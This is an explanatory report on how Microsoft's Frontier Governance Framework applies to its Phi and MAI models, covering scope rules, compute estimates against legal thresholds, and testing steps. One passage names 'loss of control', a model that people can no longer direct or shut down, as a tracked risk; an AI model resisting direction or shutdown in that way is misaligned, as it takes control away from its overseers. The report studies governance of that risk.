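# How Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework applies to the models it trains itself, from Phi to MAI

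## Microsoft's own models and the framework that covers them

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's published procedure for testing, securing and approving its most capable AI models. It covers only severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Microsoft issued the first version in February 2025 and a revised one in February 2026. When the first version appeared, Microsoft was known in AI mainly as an investor in OpenAI and a seller of OpenAI's models, so a procedure for its own frontier models could seem a little hypothetical. Microsoft has since trained a reasoning model with nearly a trillion parameters and built coding and cybersecurity models from it, so readers can now ask whether the company applied the framework to a particular model.

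### Who builds what

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft research teams have released since 2023. The MAI models come from a different division, Microsoft AI. According to Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)*, a detailed secondary source, Microsoft announced the division on 19 March 2024 and put Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan in charge of it, with responsibility for the Copilot assistant and model research.

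Microsoft also sells other companies' models through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. One Copilot product can combine OpenAI, Phi and MAI models, so users can learn little from a product's name about who trained the models in it. Who trained a model matters because Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as governing "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". On the natural reading, reselling an OpenAI model does not bring it under the framework, although enough further training by Microsoft would.

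In August 2025, Microsoft launched its first in-house MAI models, a chat model and a speech model meant mostly for Copilot features, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*. Two months later, a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, and its stated ambition grew. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models at once, described a "superintelligence lab" in the making, and predicted that the compute behind frontier models would grow another thousandfold in three years. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose frontier model.

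### How developers make and release a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pre-training, engineers split large amounts of text and code into word fragments called tokens, run them through the model, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to the Systems Analysis Wiki, its main pre-training stage used 30 trillion tokens and 8,192 Nvidia chips. Two later stages on longer passages brought the total to about 33.55 trillion tokens.

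Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1, for example, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on roughly 110,000 safety examples and 350,000 multilingual examples about subjects on which the original refused to answer or gave slanted answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given an answer to copy. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by running a program's tests, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

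Real models go through several of these steps in sequence, and often start from a relative. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) sets out such a sequence:

1. Engineers began with a compressed, partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1.
2. They fine-tuned it lightly on curated examples of following instructions and using tools.
3. They trained it on about 2 million synthetic tasks, easier ones first.
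4. They finished with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 practice environments.

Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes the cybersecurity model as a specialised fine-tune of MAI-Code-1-Flash, which itself started from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1. Determining whether the framework covered these models therefore requires deciding whether each one counts as a new model or a modification of an old one, because that can change which rule applies.

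Most of the large MAI language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. MAI-Thinking-1 has 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight per token. Developers therefore quote two sizes for such a model. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 962 billion parameters in total, which the operator has to store, and about 34.7 billion active parameters, which the model uses for each token.

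The distinction matters for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators use compute as a rough stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to run a token through the network and about four to work out the adjustments. For MAI-Thinking-1 this gives

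$$6 \times (34.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (33.55 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is a rough estimate from the published sizes, not a figure from Microsoft, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which may be substantial for a reasoning model. Using the total parameter count in the same formula would give about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$, nearly 28 times as much, which is one reason to be wary of compute estimates when it is unclear which $N$ was used.

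Compute is also an imprecise measure of a model's skill in a narrow area. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has only 5 billion active parameters, but Microsoft trained it specifically to find, confirm and patch software vulnerabilities.

How a developer releases a model affects what it can do about problems later. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 with open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. Microsoft retired its own hosted version on 27 February 2026, but the files stayed up for download, and no developer can recall copies that other people already hold. Most other MAI models run only inside Microsoft's services, where the company can watch for abuse and switch a model off. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft will also license weights to customers who want to fine-tune the models for their own businesses, an arrangement between these two.

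A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing its intended uses, limits and test results. Cards vary a lot in how much they disclose, even within one company. The MAI-Code-1.1-Flash card gives a parameter count, training dates and the names of the security benchmarks that Microsoft ran. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has the entry "The provider has not supplied this information" under several headings, and refers the reader to a separate technical paper for the safety evaluations. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2 Model Card* (2026) gives the model's size only as a range of 10 to 50 billion parameters, while Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* (2026), from less than three months later, gives 20 billion.

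Red teaming means attacking a model before release to find out how it fails. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), written for an international reporting scheme, describes how the company divides this work by risk. Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018 and independent of the product teams, attacks the models and products that the company designates as high risk. Developers generally red team everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch.

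### A general program and a stricter procedure on top

A frontier safety framework is a company's written account of what it will do as its models become more dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, lists the usual parts. The developer names severe risks and sets capability thresholds for them. It then tests models against the thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one and could enable serious harm without them. Much of the value comes from setting the thresholds before testing, because a developer that sees its results first can more easily choose a definition of danger that its models don't meet.

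Microsoft traces its framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with the support of governments. The 2025 version followed nine months later. The 2026 version also serves legal compliance. In its change log, Microsoft ties the revision to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York, and it lists "aligning the scope" with regulation among the changes.

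The same revision lengthened the list of tracked high-risk capabilities, the dangerous abilities that Microsoft tests for under the framework. The 2025 version had three:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyberoperations
- advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research without human help

The 2026 version added two risks: harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

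The framework sits on top of Microsoft's Responsible AI program, the company's general rules for every AI model and product it develops or deploys. These rules apply to a small Phi model whether or not the framework does. Microsoft says the program has teams map, measure and manage risks of all kinds, from violent or sexual content to the reproduction of copyrighted text. Some categories of use require extra steps. For instance, a team whose system could affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights has to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI.

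The upper layer applies only to the most capable models, and Microsoft says it does not want to impose these requirements on weaker ones. The lack of a framework assessment is therefore not in itself a breach, since the model may have fallen outside the scope. A list of safety tests in a model card does not show that the framework was applied, because the general program also calls for safety testing. A published risk level for the tracked capabilities would be better evidence, because the ratings of low, medium, high and critical belong to the framework.

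Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers a model if it falls under the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU AI Act, or if Microsoft has fine-tuned an existing model with more than a third of the compute used for the original. Microsoft first screens the model with general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning and software engineering, a step called the leading indicator assessment. If the model shows frontier capabilities, evaluators then test directly for dangerous abilities and assign a risk level to each. If every level is low or medium, Microsoft may deploy the model under the ordinary rules of its Responsible AI program. If any is high or critical, the company has to add safety and security measures and test again until the rating comes down, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating. Executive officers or their delegates make the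 final decision on release. In the step that outsiders can most easily check, Microsoft undertakes to publish information about the model's capabilities and limits, the relevant evaluations and the risk classification, with some allowance for security and trade secrets.

### The models, from Phi to November 2026

Microsoft announced its latest releases at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft, 2026) covers these models, which include two coding models, a cybersecurity model and a new image model.

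In the table below, dates, sizes and access details for the models up to June 2026 come from the Systems Analysis Wiki and Microsoft's model cards, including the *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026). Access details for the November models come from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026) and, for the cybersecurity model, IT之家's *微软最具性价比网安 AI 模型 MAI Cyber 2 Flash 登场*. "B" stands for billion parameters. An entry in the last column shows only that a document exists, not how good it is or which layer of rules it belongs to. "None found" means that a document may still have been published.

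| Date | Model | Size | Access | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | Phi family | Small; varies by release | Varies by release | Varies by release |
| Spring 2025 | MAI-DS-R1 | 671B total | Open weights | Microsoft's own evaluation results |
| 28 August 2025 | MAI-1-preview | Not disclosed | Public testing on the LMArena comparison site; Copilot | None found |
| 28 August 2025 | MAI-Voice-1 | Not disclosed | Copilot; later Foundry | None found |
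| 13 October 2025 | MAI-Image-1 | Not disclosed | LMArena; later Bing Image Creator | None found |
| 19 March 2026 | MAI-Image-2 | 10B–50B | MAI Playground; later Foundry | Model card |
| 2 June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 962B total, 34.7B active | Private preview in Foundry | Model card and technical paper |
| 2 June 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | 137B total, 5B active | GitHub Copilot | Model card |
| 2 June 2026 | MAI-Image-2.5 | 20B | Foundry, MAI Playground and Microsoft products | Model card |
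| Second half of 2026 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 137B total, 5B active | Inside MDASH, Microsoft's vulnerability scanner | Model card |
| 11 August 2026 | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 138B total, 5B active | GitHub Copilot | Model card |
| 17 November 2026 | MAI Code 2 | Not found | GitHub Copilot | None found |
| 17 November 2026 | MAI Code 2 Flash | Not found | GitHub Copilot | None found |
| 17 November 2026 | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Not found | Microsoft security products only, from mid-December | None found |
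| 17 November 2026 | MAI Image 2.7 | Not found | Bing Image Creator and Foundry | None found |

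## Deciding whether a model falls under the framework

A model falls under the framework if it meets the condition for the leading indicator assessment, the benchmark screen that comes before any test for dangerous abilities. Microsoft rewrote that condition almost entirely between the 2025 and 2026 versions, so which condition applies depends on the model's release date. Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, predates both. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 and MAI-1-preview while the 2025 version was in force, and MAI-Thinking-1 while the 2026 version was in force.

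Being in scope by itself only requires Microsoft to run the screen several times during development, repeat it at least every six months, and give the model a baseline level of security. Under the framework, a model outside the scope has none of these requirements and gets no risk level.

### The 2025 rule: aims, expectations and a high compute limit

In the 2025 version, Microsoft undertook to screen a model if any one of these was true:

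- teams at the company were "optimizing for frontier capabilities"
- Microsoft otherwise expected that the model might have frontier capabilities
- pre-training had used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP

A footnote defined frontier capabilities in terms of six general skills: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A model had frontier capabilities if it made a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of these skills, or if it exceeded frontier performance in most of them (at least four).

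That definition is demanding, because a model that only matches the best existing one would not meet it, and the standard rises whenever another developer releases something better. Microsoft did not put a number on "significant" or specify whose frontier it meant, though the natural reading is the best model from any developer.

The trigger was much easier to meet than the definition, because it depended on what a team was trying to build. A team that aimed past the frontier and fell short was still supposed to run the screen. The trigger applied to models of any size, so a small model designed to beat every rival at software engineering was in scope. Outsiders can't easily check what a team was aiming for. Microsoft's planning documents would show it, but the public has only launch announcements and technical papers, in which Microsoft has its own reasons to use the word "frontier" freely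 or to avoid it.

The compute limit worked as a backstop. Microsoft called the correlation between pre-training compute and performance imperfect, and promised to revisit the limit as training became more efficient and as developers found ways to improve models outside pre-training. MAI-Thinking-1 would have needed about 480 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the limit, 16 times what Microsoft used. Only pre-training compute counted, so no amount of reinforcement learning could have put a model over it.

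### The 2026 rule: whatever the frontier laws cover

Under the 2026 version, Microsoft screens any model that is in scope for frontier requirements under applicable laws. Microsoft gives three examples: the EU's AI Act, a California law called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (TFAIA), and the RAISE Act in New York, whose initials stand for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Microsoft also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned. It no longer uses the earlier tests of aim and expectation.

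Microsoft doesn't repeat the legal thresholds, so a reader has to take them from the laws.

| Law | Compute threshold | Compute that counts | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, as a presumption | All training compute before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California's TFAIA | Above $10^{26}$ operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | 1 January 2026 |
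| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Follows California's definition closely | 1 January 2027 |

The legal test in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the developer can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

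The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data and benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use it. Designation would bring the model under EU law, and so under Microsoft's framework.

The 2026 version still has a capability test through the EU's definition, which is wider than Microsoft's old one. A model that only matches the best existing models can have high-impact capabilities under the EU's definition, whereas Microsoft's required it to exceed them. The 2026 version no longer includes the test that Microsoft applied to its own plans before there were any results.

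The revision considerably widens the scope for large models. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft had to screen a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of pre-training only if it was aiming for frontier capabilities or expected them. Under the 2026 version, the EU presumption brings that model in automatically if EU law applies to it. If Microsoft kept it out of the European market, the state laws' higher threshold would leave it out. Microsoft sells Copilot and Foundry in Europe, so the lower EU threshold applies to most of its commercial models.

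The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but Microsoft kept its own compute threshold of $10^{26}$ until February 2026. For about six months, EU law could therefore presume a model dangerous at a level of compute that didn't by itself trigger Microsoft's screen. MAI-1-preview came out during that period.

The 2026 version can exclude small, specialised models that the 2025 version covered. For example, the 2025 version would cover a model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP if its team meant it to surpass every rival at software engineering. The 2026 version would not, unless the model meets the EU's capability test, the Commission designates it, or it counts as a substantial fine-tune. This change could affect Microsoft's coding and cybersecurity models. A model with 5 billion active parameters, trained from scratch, would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach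 even the EU's compute threshold, roughly ten times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on.

### An undefined term at the next gate

Microsoft previously used the term "frontier capabilities" to decide which models to screen. In the 2026 version, it uses the term only to decide which screened models go on to the deeper capability assessment, and it has removed the footnote that defined the term.

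The 2025 version also used the phrase for this second purpose, so the edit removed a public standard from the one step where the framework still relies on it. A reader who knows a model's compute and where Microsoft sells it can now often work out whether Microsoft should have run the screen, but not what score would have sent the model on to the next stage. The old definition is still the best available guide to what Microsoft means, but the 2026 version doesn't bind the company to it.

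The framework still has a footnote listing conditions for including a benchmark, one of which is that the best models should typically score below 70% on it. This stops Microsoft from screening with tests on which every strong model gets nearly full marks, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

### Fine-tuned models and the one-third rule

The 2025 version had no separate rule for fine-tuned models. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft runs the screen when it fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the base model's training compute. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties.

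If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, it assumes $10^{25}$ FLOP, which puts the limit at about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Where the compute is known, the limit moves with the base:

$$C_{\text{fine-tune}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{base}}$$

A third of Phi-4's compute, for instance, is about $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, enough to train a model of that size on another 3.3 trillion tokens. Under a literal reading of the rule, Microsoft would have to screen such a fine-tune even though the finished model would be far below every legal threshold. Microsoft may have intended the rule only for large base models, since the footnote with the $10^{25}$ default refers to third-party *frontier* models, but the main text has no such restriction.

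The rule is harder to apply to repeated fine-tuning, because the 2026 version doesn't specify whether to compare each model with the one just before it or with the original base. Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes a model three times, each time using 30% of the total compute spent so far. No step crosses the line when compared with the model just before it. But the final model has used $1.3^3 \approx 2.2$ times the original compute, so the three steps together add about 120% of the base, and the rule clearly applies if Microsoft compares that sum with the base.

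Microsoft builds models in chains, such as the one from MAI-Thinking-1 to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but the ambiguity may not matter much here. If the base is MAI-Thinking-1, a third of its estimated compute is about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. To use that much, a descendant with 5 billion active parameters would need roughly 78 trillion tokens of fine-tuning, more than twice as many as MAI-Thinking-1's own pre-training and mid-training combined.

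That calculation applies only to the one-third question. The legal thresholds count compute cumulatively, and California's definition expressly includes compute from a modified model's original training run. Much of a parent model's compute can therefore count toward a small descendant's total, even if the fine-tuning itself used little.

### Four models, worked through

Multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six gives a usable estimate of training compute when the developer publishes both numbers. Phi-4 uses every parameter on every token, so all its parameters count as active. Microsoft disclosed neither the size of MAI-1-preview nor its training tokens, so the estimate for that model is based on the rough number of chips used to train it, which Microsoft did disclose. All the totals below are estimates, not figures Microsoft has published.

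| Model | Published inputs | Assumptions | Estimated compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B parameters; about 10T tokens | None beyond the formula | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | About 8% of the EU threshold |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft's fine-tuning only) | About 460,000 examples; 37B active parameters | 2,000 tokens per example; one pass through the data | $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | About 1/5,000 of the one-third limit |
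| MAI-1-preview | About 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips | $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per chip; 40% utilisation | $5.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP per day | Passes $10^{25}$ in about 19 days and $10^{26}$ in about 193 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7B active parameters; 33.55T tokens | Leaves out reinforcement learning | $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | About 70% of the EU threshold |

Phi-4 is the easy case. Its actual training compute would have to be twelve times the estimate to trigger the EU presumption, and more than a hundred times the estimate to reach the state laws' thresholds or Microsoft's old limit.

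**MAI-DS-R1** is nearly as clear. The figure of 2,000 tokens per example is a guess, but no reasonable change to it would alter the answer. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so one third is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. To use that much on 460,000 examples, Microsoft would have needed more than 10 million tokens per example.

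The one-third test is also retrospective, since Microsoft released the model before writing the rule. Under the 2025 version, the relevant question was whether Microsoft was aiming for or expected frontier capabilities. The safety and multilingual examples Microsoft used don't look like an attempt to exceed the frontier in reasoning or software engineering.

#### MAI-1-preview: a question of weeks

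For MAI-1-preview, the estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the fraction of that peak the developer achieves, and by the training time:

$$C \approx n_{\text{chips}} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

With 15,000 chips at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, the cluster performs $6 \times 10^{18}$ useful operations per second, so a training run on it passes the EU threshold in about 19 days.

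The 40% utilisation figure may be too high. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical paper on its later model, reports about 20% on newer GB200 chips. Chips and software differ, so that figure doesn't apply directly, but at 20% the two crossings would come at about 39 and 386 days.

Microsoft hasn't published the training time. If it used the full cluster for a couple of months, the model took between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP to train at either assumed utilisation, above the EU's threshold and below the limit in the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework. Reaching Microsoft's limit would take more than six months of continuous training, even at the higher utilisation. A short run, or one that used only part of the cluster, could have stayed below both.

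Microsoft launched MAI-1-preview on 28 August 2025, less than four weeks after the EU rules for general-purpose models took effect. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, but MAI-1-preview was released too late to qualify. There is therefore a fair chance that EU law presumed the model to pose systemic risk from its first day on the European market, whereas Microsoft's framework required a screen only if the company was aiming for frontier capabilities or expected them.

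#### MAI-Thinking-1: close enough for reinforcement learning to matter

Unlike the other three, MAI-Thinking-1 is close to a threshold and subject to the 2026 version, so its estimate deserves a check. Microsoft AI gives enough detail about its hardware to provide one. It pre-trained the base model on 8,192 chips at about 20% of a peak speed of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. It also reports 51 hours of overhead and "goodput" of 90%, meaning that the ideal training time was 90% of the actual time. If 51 hours was a tenth of the run, the other nine tenths came to 459 hours, and

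$$8{,}192 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.20 \times (459 \times 3{,}600) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That covers the 30 trillion tokens of the main pre-training stage. The parameter formula gives $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ for the same stage, so two fairly independent methods agree to within about 10%. Some of the difference probably comes from attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Microsoft AI includes attention in its utilisation figure, while the parameter formula mostly leaves it out. Adding the later training on longer passages brings the hardware-based total to about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$.

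The model is then between $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP short of the EU threshold, and reinforcement learning may or may not have made up the difference. The paper's sections on reinforcement learning and on the computing cluster give no compute total for this stage, so it is only possible to calculate how much would be enough to reach the threshold.

In reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its attempts, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on those tokens then costs about six more. If Microsoft AI generated each token and trained on it once, the cost is eight operations per parameter per token, and closing the larger gap takes

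$$\frac{10^{25} - 7.0 \times 10^{24}}{8 \times 34.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens},$$

or about 11 trillion. The hardware-based total lowers this to about 9 trillion.

The real figure may be lower still, because the software discarded much of the model's output. For each problem, Microsoft AI first sampled 16 attempts and dropped the problem if the model succeeded too rarely or too often. Otherwise it sampled a full set of 128 attempts, which it could also discard. If the model generated four tokens for every one it trained on, each trained token would take 14 operations per parameter, and about 6 trillion trained tokens would close the gap. This assumes that discarded attempts count. The EU's inclusion of synthetic data generation suggests that they do, but doesn't settle the question.

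Is 11 trillion tokens realistic? The published settings allow some rough comparisons:

- A training batch held 7,040 packed sequences. If each were 128,000 tokens long, the longest output the model could produce, a batch would hold about 0.9 billion tokens and 11 trillion would take some 12,000 steps. Microsoft AI describes runs of "many thousands of steps", but it began with a limit of 8,000 tokens, so the early steps were far smaller.
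- The hardest part of the science and mathematics data had more than 550,000 problems. At 128 attempts each and an assumed 20,000 tokens per attempt, one pass comes to about 1.4 trillion tokens, so it would take nearly eight passes.
- The largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 chips, with 4,096 generating attempts and 768 doing the training. If those 768 ran at 20% of the same peak speed as before, they would need about 68 days to train on 11 trillion tokens.

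None of these is implausible for a company with Microsoft's resources, but each looks like more than a single run would need. The total compute is higher than that of a single run, though. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models separately, for science, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a combined model on their outputs and finished with another, lighter round of reinforcement learning. Some of the specialists' progress also came from earlier base models, because Microsoft AI reused those models' successful attempts to train later ones. A strict reading of the EU's cumulative count would include at least some of that earlier work.

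The supervised training between these rounds adds little to the model's total. It used on the order of a million worked examples at a time, and even if every example were 128,000 tokens long, a pass through them would add less than half a percent.

On these numbers, MAI-Thinking-1's training compute was more likely somewhat below $10^{25}$ FLOP than above it, but the margin is too thin to rely on. The total was clearly below the state laws' threshold of $10^{26}$, which would have taken more than 300 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to reach. Microsoft knows the exact total but the public doesn't, so outsiders can't tell whether compute alone brought the model under the 2026 version. Even if the total was below $10^{25}$, the EU's capability test or a designation by the Commission could still have brought the model in.

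## Testing, mitigating and approving a model that falls under it

Microsoft tests an in-scope model in up to two rounds, the leading indicator assessment and the deeper capability assessment. The risk levels from the second round determine what security and safeguards the model needs before release.

### The leading indicator assessment

Microsoft starts by developing scenarios for each tracked capability, with advice from outside experts. The scenarios cover who might cause the harm, how an AI model could help or hinder them, how likely and severe the result would be, and which technical steps are the hardest (Microsoft calls these "bottlenecks"). If the screen suggests that a model is too weak to help with a bottleneck, evaluators can rule out the scenario early.

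The screen measures the six general abilities that Microsoft once used to define frontier capabilities, including mathematical reasoning, tool use and software engineering, because Microsoft regards them as precursors to dangerous capabilities. It doesn't test for knowledge of weapons or hacking. Microsoft says these general abilities are the most useful early sign available now, and it intends to move towards testing for the tracked capabilities directly as evaluation methods improve.

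This is a sensible first filter for a general-purpose model, because a model that plans badly and misuses its tools is unlikely to carry out a long cyberattack. The filter is weaker for a specialised model, which could be ordinary at spatial understanding or reading long documents but very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The software engineering benchmarks would probably pick up part of that skill, but they might not pick up enough to send the model on to the second round.

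Microsoft runs the screen during and after pre-training, after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow), and before deployment. The 2025 version didn't include the run after post-training, which matters for reasoning models because they gain much of their ability at that stage. The early runs give only a partial picture, but they let Microsoft pause and add protection before there is a finished model to steal. Microsoft then repeats the screen at least every six months to catch gains from further fine-tuning and better tools.

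Microsoft acknowledged the limits of such tests in its 2025 report to the G7 scheme, writing that many widely used benchmarks aren't robust over time and translate poorly to real-world settings. If the screen flags a harmless model, Microsoft only spends some time and money on unneeded tests, whereas a dangerous model that it misses skips the deeper assessment entirely. A cautious developer would therefore set a low threshold for sending models to that assessment, but Microsoft hasn't published its threshold.

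### What the 70% rule does to the benchmarks

A benchmark must meet three conditions to enter the suite. The best models must typically score below 70% on it. It must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It must also have enough questions to allow for the randomness in a model's answers. Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks it uses.

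A benchmark can quickly stop qualifying. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was comfortably eligible when Microsoft launched MAI-1-preview but no longer eligible about a year later. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026.

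Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC-AGI-3 meets the 70% condition on the first score but not on the second, and Microsoft doesn't specify which kind of score counts.

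At that pace, Microsoft has to replace benchmarks often under the rule, possibly between six-monthly screens. Different benchmarks don't share a scale, so evaluators can't compare results across screens unless they run the old and new benchmarks side by side for a while.

The rule has no lower limit. ARC-AGI-3 easily met the rule in March 2026, but a benchmark on which every model scores below 1% can't separate strong models from weak ones. Low scores also don't prove that a benchmark is hard, because a wrong answer key holds scores down no matter how good the models are. For *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

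The condition on the number of questions pulls against the 70% rule, because very hard problems are expensive to write and the hardest benchmarks tend to be small. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ independent problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. For a model with a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so a single run could easily produce a score anywhere from 45% to 75%. With 500 problems, the range narrows to roughly 56% to 64%. Evaluators can remove some of the noise by running the same problems several times, but the sample of problems is still small.

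### The deeper capability assessment

A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to the second round, in which evaluators try to find out what it could do for a determined attacker. Microsoft has them record the capability they tested, their assumptions about the model, their method, the results and any doubts about the test's validity.

The framework doesn't prescribe particular tests. For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum describes the main kinds that developers use, and all of them have blind spots:

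- **Capture-the-flag exercises** give a model hacking tools and a practice system to break into. They are easy to score, but the model may have seen published solutions during training.
- **Cyber ranges** simulate whole networks and allow for longer attacks, though usually with nobody defending the network.
- **Benchmarks** of questions or set tasks are easy to repeat, but developers can contaminate them by training on related data, and models eventually max them out.
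- **Red-team exercises** rely on security experts who probe the model directly. They can turn up surprises, but it is hard to compare one exercise with another.
- **Controlled trials** compare people who have the model's help with people who have only other resources, such as a search engine.

Controlled trials come closest to measuring what Microsoft's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks cover, which is mostly how much a model helps a person. But they are slow, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work.

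The Forum also lists cyber benchmarks that its members have cited in their published documents. The list is incomplete, and its only entry for Microsoft is SecBench, a collection of cybersecurity questions. A high score would show that a model knows the field, but evaluators would need other evidence to tell whether it could find a new vulnerability. The Forum thinks no single test is likely to show whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. It recommends combining several tests, with particular attention to bottlenecks such as writing complex malware or moving deeper into a network after the first break-in.

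#### Getting the most out of the model

Ordinary testing can underestimate what a model is able to do. The model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, or fail at a task because it lacks the right tools. Evaluators therefore use capability elicitation, which means improving the model's performance before measuring it. Microsoft's methods include fine-tuning the model on the ability being tested, optimising the prompts, giving the model tools and having several copies work together.

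Microsoft says the effort put into elicitation should match the resources of the attackers in each scenario. For an amateur, that might mean good prompts and free software. For a well-funded group that could obtain the weights, it would include fine-tuning to remove refusals. A published result such as "the model failed 90% of the tasks" is therefore hard to interpret unless Microsoft also describes the elicitation. If the evaluators left refusals switched on, the model may have refused tasks it was able to do.

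#### Outside testers

In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to involve outside experts "as appropriate". Under the 2026 version, it brings in qualified third parties in ways that suit the model's risk profile. Sometimes they get access to run their own tests, and sometimes they only review tests that Microsoft ran. A review provides much less scrutiny, because reviewers can't learn what additional tests would have shown. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders. Microsoft promises to disclose the extent of outside involvement "where applicable".

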